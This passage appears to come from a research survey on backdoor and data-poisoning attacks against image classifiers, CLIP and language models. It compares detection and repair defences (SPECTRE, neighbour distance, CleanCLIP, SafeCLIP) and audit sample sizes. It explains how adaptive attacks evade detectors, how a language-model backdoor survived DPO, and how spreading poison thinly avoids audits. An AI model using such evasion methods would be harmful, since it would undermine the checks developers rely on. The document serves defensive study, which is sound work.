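The adapted attacks left the correct labels on some pictures with the trigger. The trigger alone then didn't predict the label, so the network had to use the rest of the picture too, and the poisoned pictures ended up among clean ones. The attacks also used weaker and more varied triggers in training than at test time. After SPECTRE cleaned the data, the earlier attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time, while the adapted ones succeeded 69% and 95% of the time.

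Hiding the poison has drawbacks for the attacker. In one attack, it lowered the success rate from 89% to 77% before any defence was applied. The poison also became much easier to detect when the number of mislabelled pictures rose to 1,000.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no detector can work without assumptions, because a trigger is just another feature of the data. They pasted hats onto training pictures of cats and left the labels correct. The trained network then tended to answer "cat" when they added a hat to other pictures. Some triggers exist without tampering. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball". A defence has to assume some difference between planted triggers and natural ones, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

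### Rare poison in captioned pictures

CLIP learns from captions rather than class labels, so defences that sort activations by class can't be applied to it directly. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) found that general methods for detecting outliers work well on CLIP's training data. One method takes a random batch of 1,024 pictures and measures how far the model places each picture from its nearest neighbours. If 0.01% of the data is poisoned, a poisoned picture has a 90% chance of being the only one in its batch. It then has no similar pictures nearby, so it stands out.

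The table compares this method with two detectors built for supervised learning. Anti-backdoor learning flags examples with unusually low training loss, and cognitive distillation finds the smallest part of a picture that produces the same output. The scores measure how reliably each detector ranks poisoned pictures above clean ones, and 50% is no better than guessing.

| Attack and image network | Anti-backdoor learning | Cognitive distillation | Distance to neighbours |
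|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, ResNet-50 | 27.9% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| Patch with correct captions, ResNet-50 | 63.5% | 48.7% | 96.8% |
| Patch, vision transformer | 29.2% | 8.4% | 98.5% |
| Patch with correct captions, vision transformer | 57.8% | 50.3% | 69.2% |

The neighbour method did poorly only in the last row, where the attack succeeded just 19% of the time. A developer could also use ResNet-50 to clean the data and then train a different network on what remains.

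Even these high scores come with many false alarms. The researchers removed the most suspicious 10% of the data, which cut the success rate of most attacks to below 1%. Removing 1% was enough against the patch, but at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, that still discards about 100 clean pictures for each poisoned one. Accuracy barely fell, partly because some of the discarded pictures were useless, such as notices that an image was no longer available.

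The search also found a backdoor that apparently nobody had planted. The public 2018 dataset contained 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake with identical captions. A publicly released model trained on a larger dataset had learned the same trigger. When the researchers recovered a trigger pattern from that model and added it to test pictures, it worked on 98.9% of them.

### Repairing a poisoned model

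If the model is already trained, a developer can try to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on trusted data. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of doing this on a model trained on a poisoned set of 3 million captioned pictures. The label-free repair used 100,000 clean picture-caption pairs. It trained the model to match pictures with their captions, and also to match each picture and each caption with an altered copy of itself, which weakens the link between the trigger and the false captions. The labelled repair trained the image encoder on 50,000 correctly labelled pictures. The table shows how often the backdoor worked.

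| Repair | 75 poisoned pairs | 1,500 poisoned pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 99.9% |
| Label-free | 2.4% | 7.7% |
| With labels | 0.15% | 0% |

The repair that used labels worked better, but it produces a classifier limited to a fixed list of 1,000 classes. The label-free repair keeps a model that can match any picture with any caption.

Both repairs also depend on trusted data. When the label-free repair used 10,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, the backdoor still worked 53% of the time. When Bansal and colleagues used the same label-free losses during the original training, on poisoned data, three of four attacks still succeeded at least 88% of the time. The repair with labels removed the backdoor with 5,000 pictures, but the classifier's accuracy was only 12%, compared with 41% with 50,000 pictures.

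*Perturb and Recover* (2024) reports that the label-free repair fails against structured triggers that don't resemble the alterations it uses. When stripes were added to the alterations, the repair removed a striped trigger but not one made of text. Labelled training doesn't reliably remove backdoors from language models either. Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor survived clean training that included DPO on human labels.

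*Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2024) introduced SafeCLIP, which needs no trusted set because it filters the data during training. The model first learns from pictures and captions separately. It groups a picture of a cat with other pictures of cats, and the picture's false caption about a plane with other captions about planes. After one brief pass that links pictures with captions, SafeCLIP treats the pairs that match most closely as safe. From then on, the model learns to match pictures with captions only from safe pairs, and the safe set grows as training continues.

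On 3 million pairs, this cut the success rate of attacks on chosen pictures from 94% to zero, and of backdoor attacks from as much as 100% to at most 0.3%, with little effect on accuracy. But the filter has to be strict. In a sample of a million pairs, it initially accepted only 11% of the data, and loosening it to accept 45% raised the poisoning rate in the safe set about 17-fold. The researchers also used poisoned pictures with correct captions to attack the stage that learns from pictures alone, and none of these attacks succeeded.

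In Huang, Erfani and colleagues' later comparison, SafeCLIP's filter scored 46% to 86% with ResNet-50, well below the neighbour method. But SafeCLIP doesn't rely on one round of filtering, so a weak score doesn't mean the whole defence fails.

### Failures that look like success

The researchers in all these experiments knew which examples they had poisoned, but a developer mostly sees accuracy figures, which a backdoor barely changes. When Bansal and colleagues put a backdoor into a released CLIP model, its accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 58.4%, although the trigger worked 94.6% of the time. Backdoors in poisoned reward models are equally hard to notice.

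Without labels, a developer may have no accuracy figure, only the method's own confidence. Majority voting can make a model as certain of a wrong answer as of a right one, and a CCS probe that has learned an expert's opinion can have as low a loss as one that has learned the truth. To tell a sound method from a corrupted one, the developer needs some answers from a source the attacker hasn't influenced.

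The number of trusted answers a developer needs to detect errors depends on how rare the errors are. If a share p of the outputs is wrong, the chance that n random checks against trusted answers find no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 5%. A developer who finds no errors in 300 checks can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Ruling out an error rate of p at that confidence takes about 3/p checks, so 0.1% takes about 3,000 and 0.01% takes about 30,000.

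A few hundred labels are enough to notice that a model has collapsed or that a detector follows political leaning instead of accuracy. They are almost no help in finding a trigger that appears in one input in a million, which would take about 3 million checks. If the attacker uses the trigger only after release, no earlier sample will contain it.

This calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every error, which is unrealistic for preferences. If an auditor disagrees with honest annotators on 25% of comparisons and an attacker flips 1% of all labels at random, disagreement rises to only 25.5%. The auditor would need roughly 50,000 checks to detect that change reliably.

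False labels are much easier to find when the developer knows who wrote each label. If one of 40 contractors wrote all the false labels, they would make up 40% of that person's work, and the rate of disagreement with that person's labels would rise from 25% to 45%. Checking about 75 labels per contractor, or 3,000 in all, would probably expose the attacker. A developer can similarly group web text by site, but an attacker who posts comments on thousands of sites would leave very little text on each.
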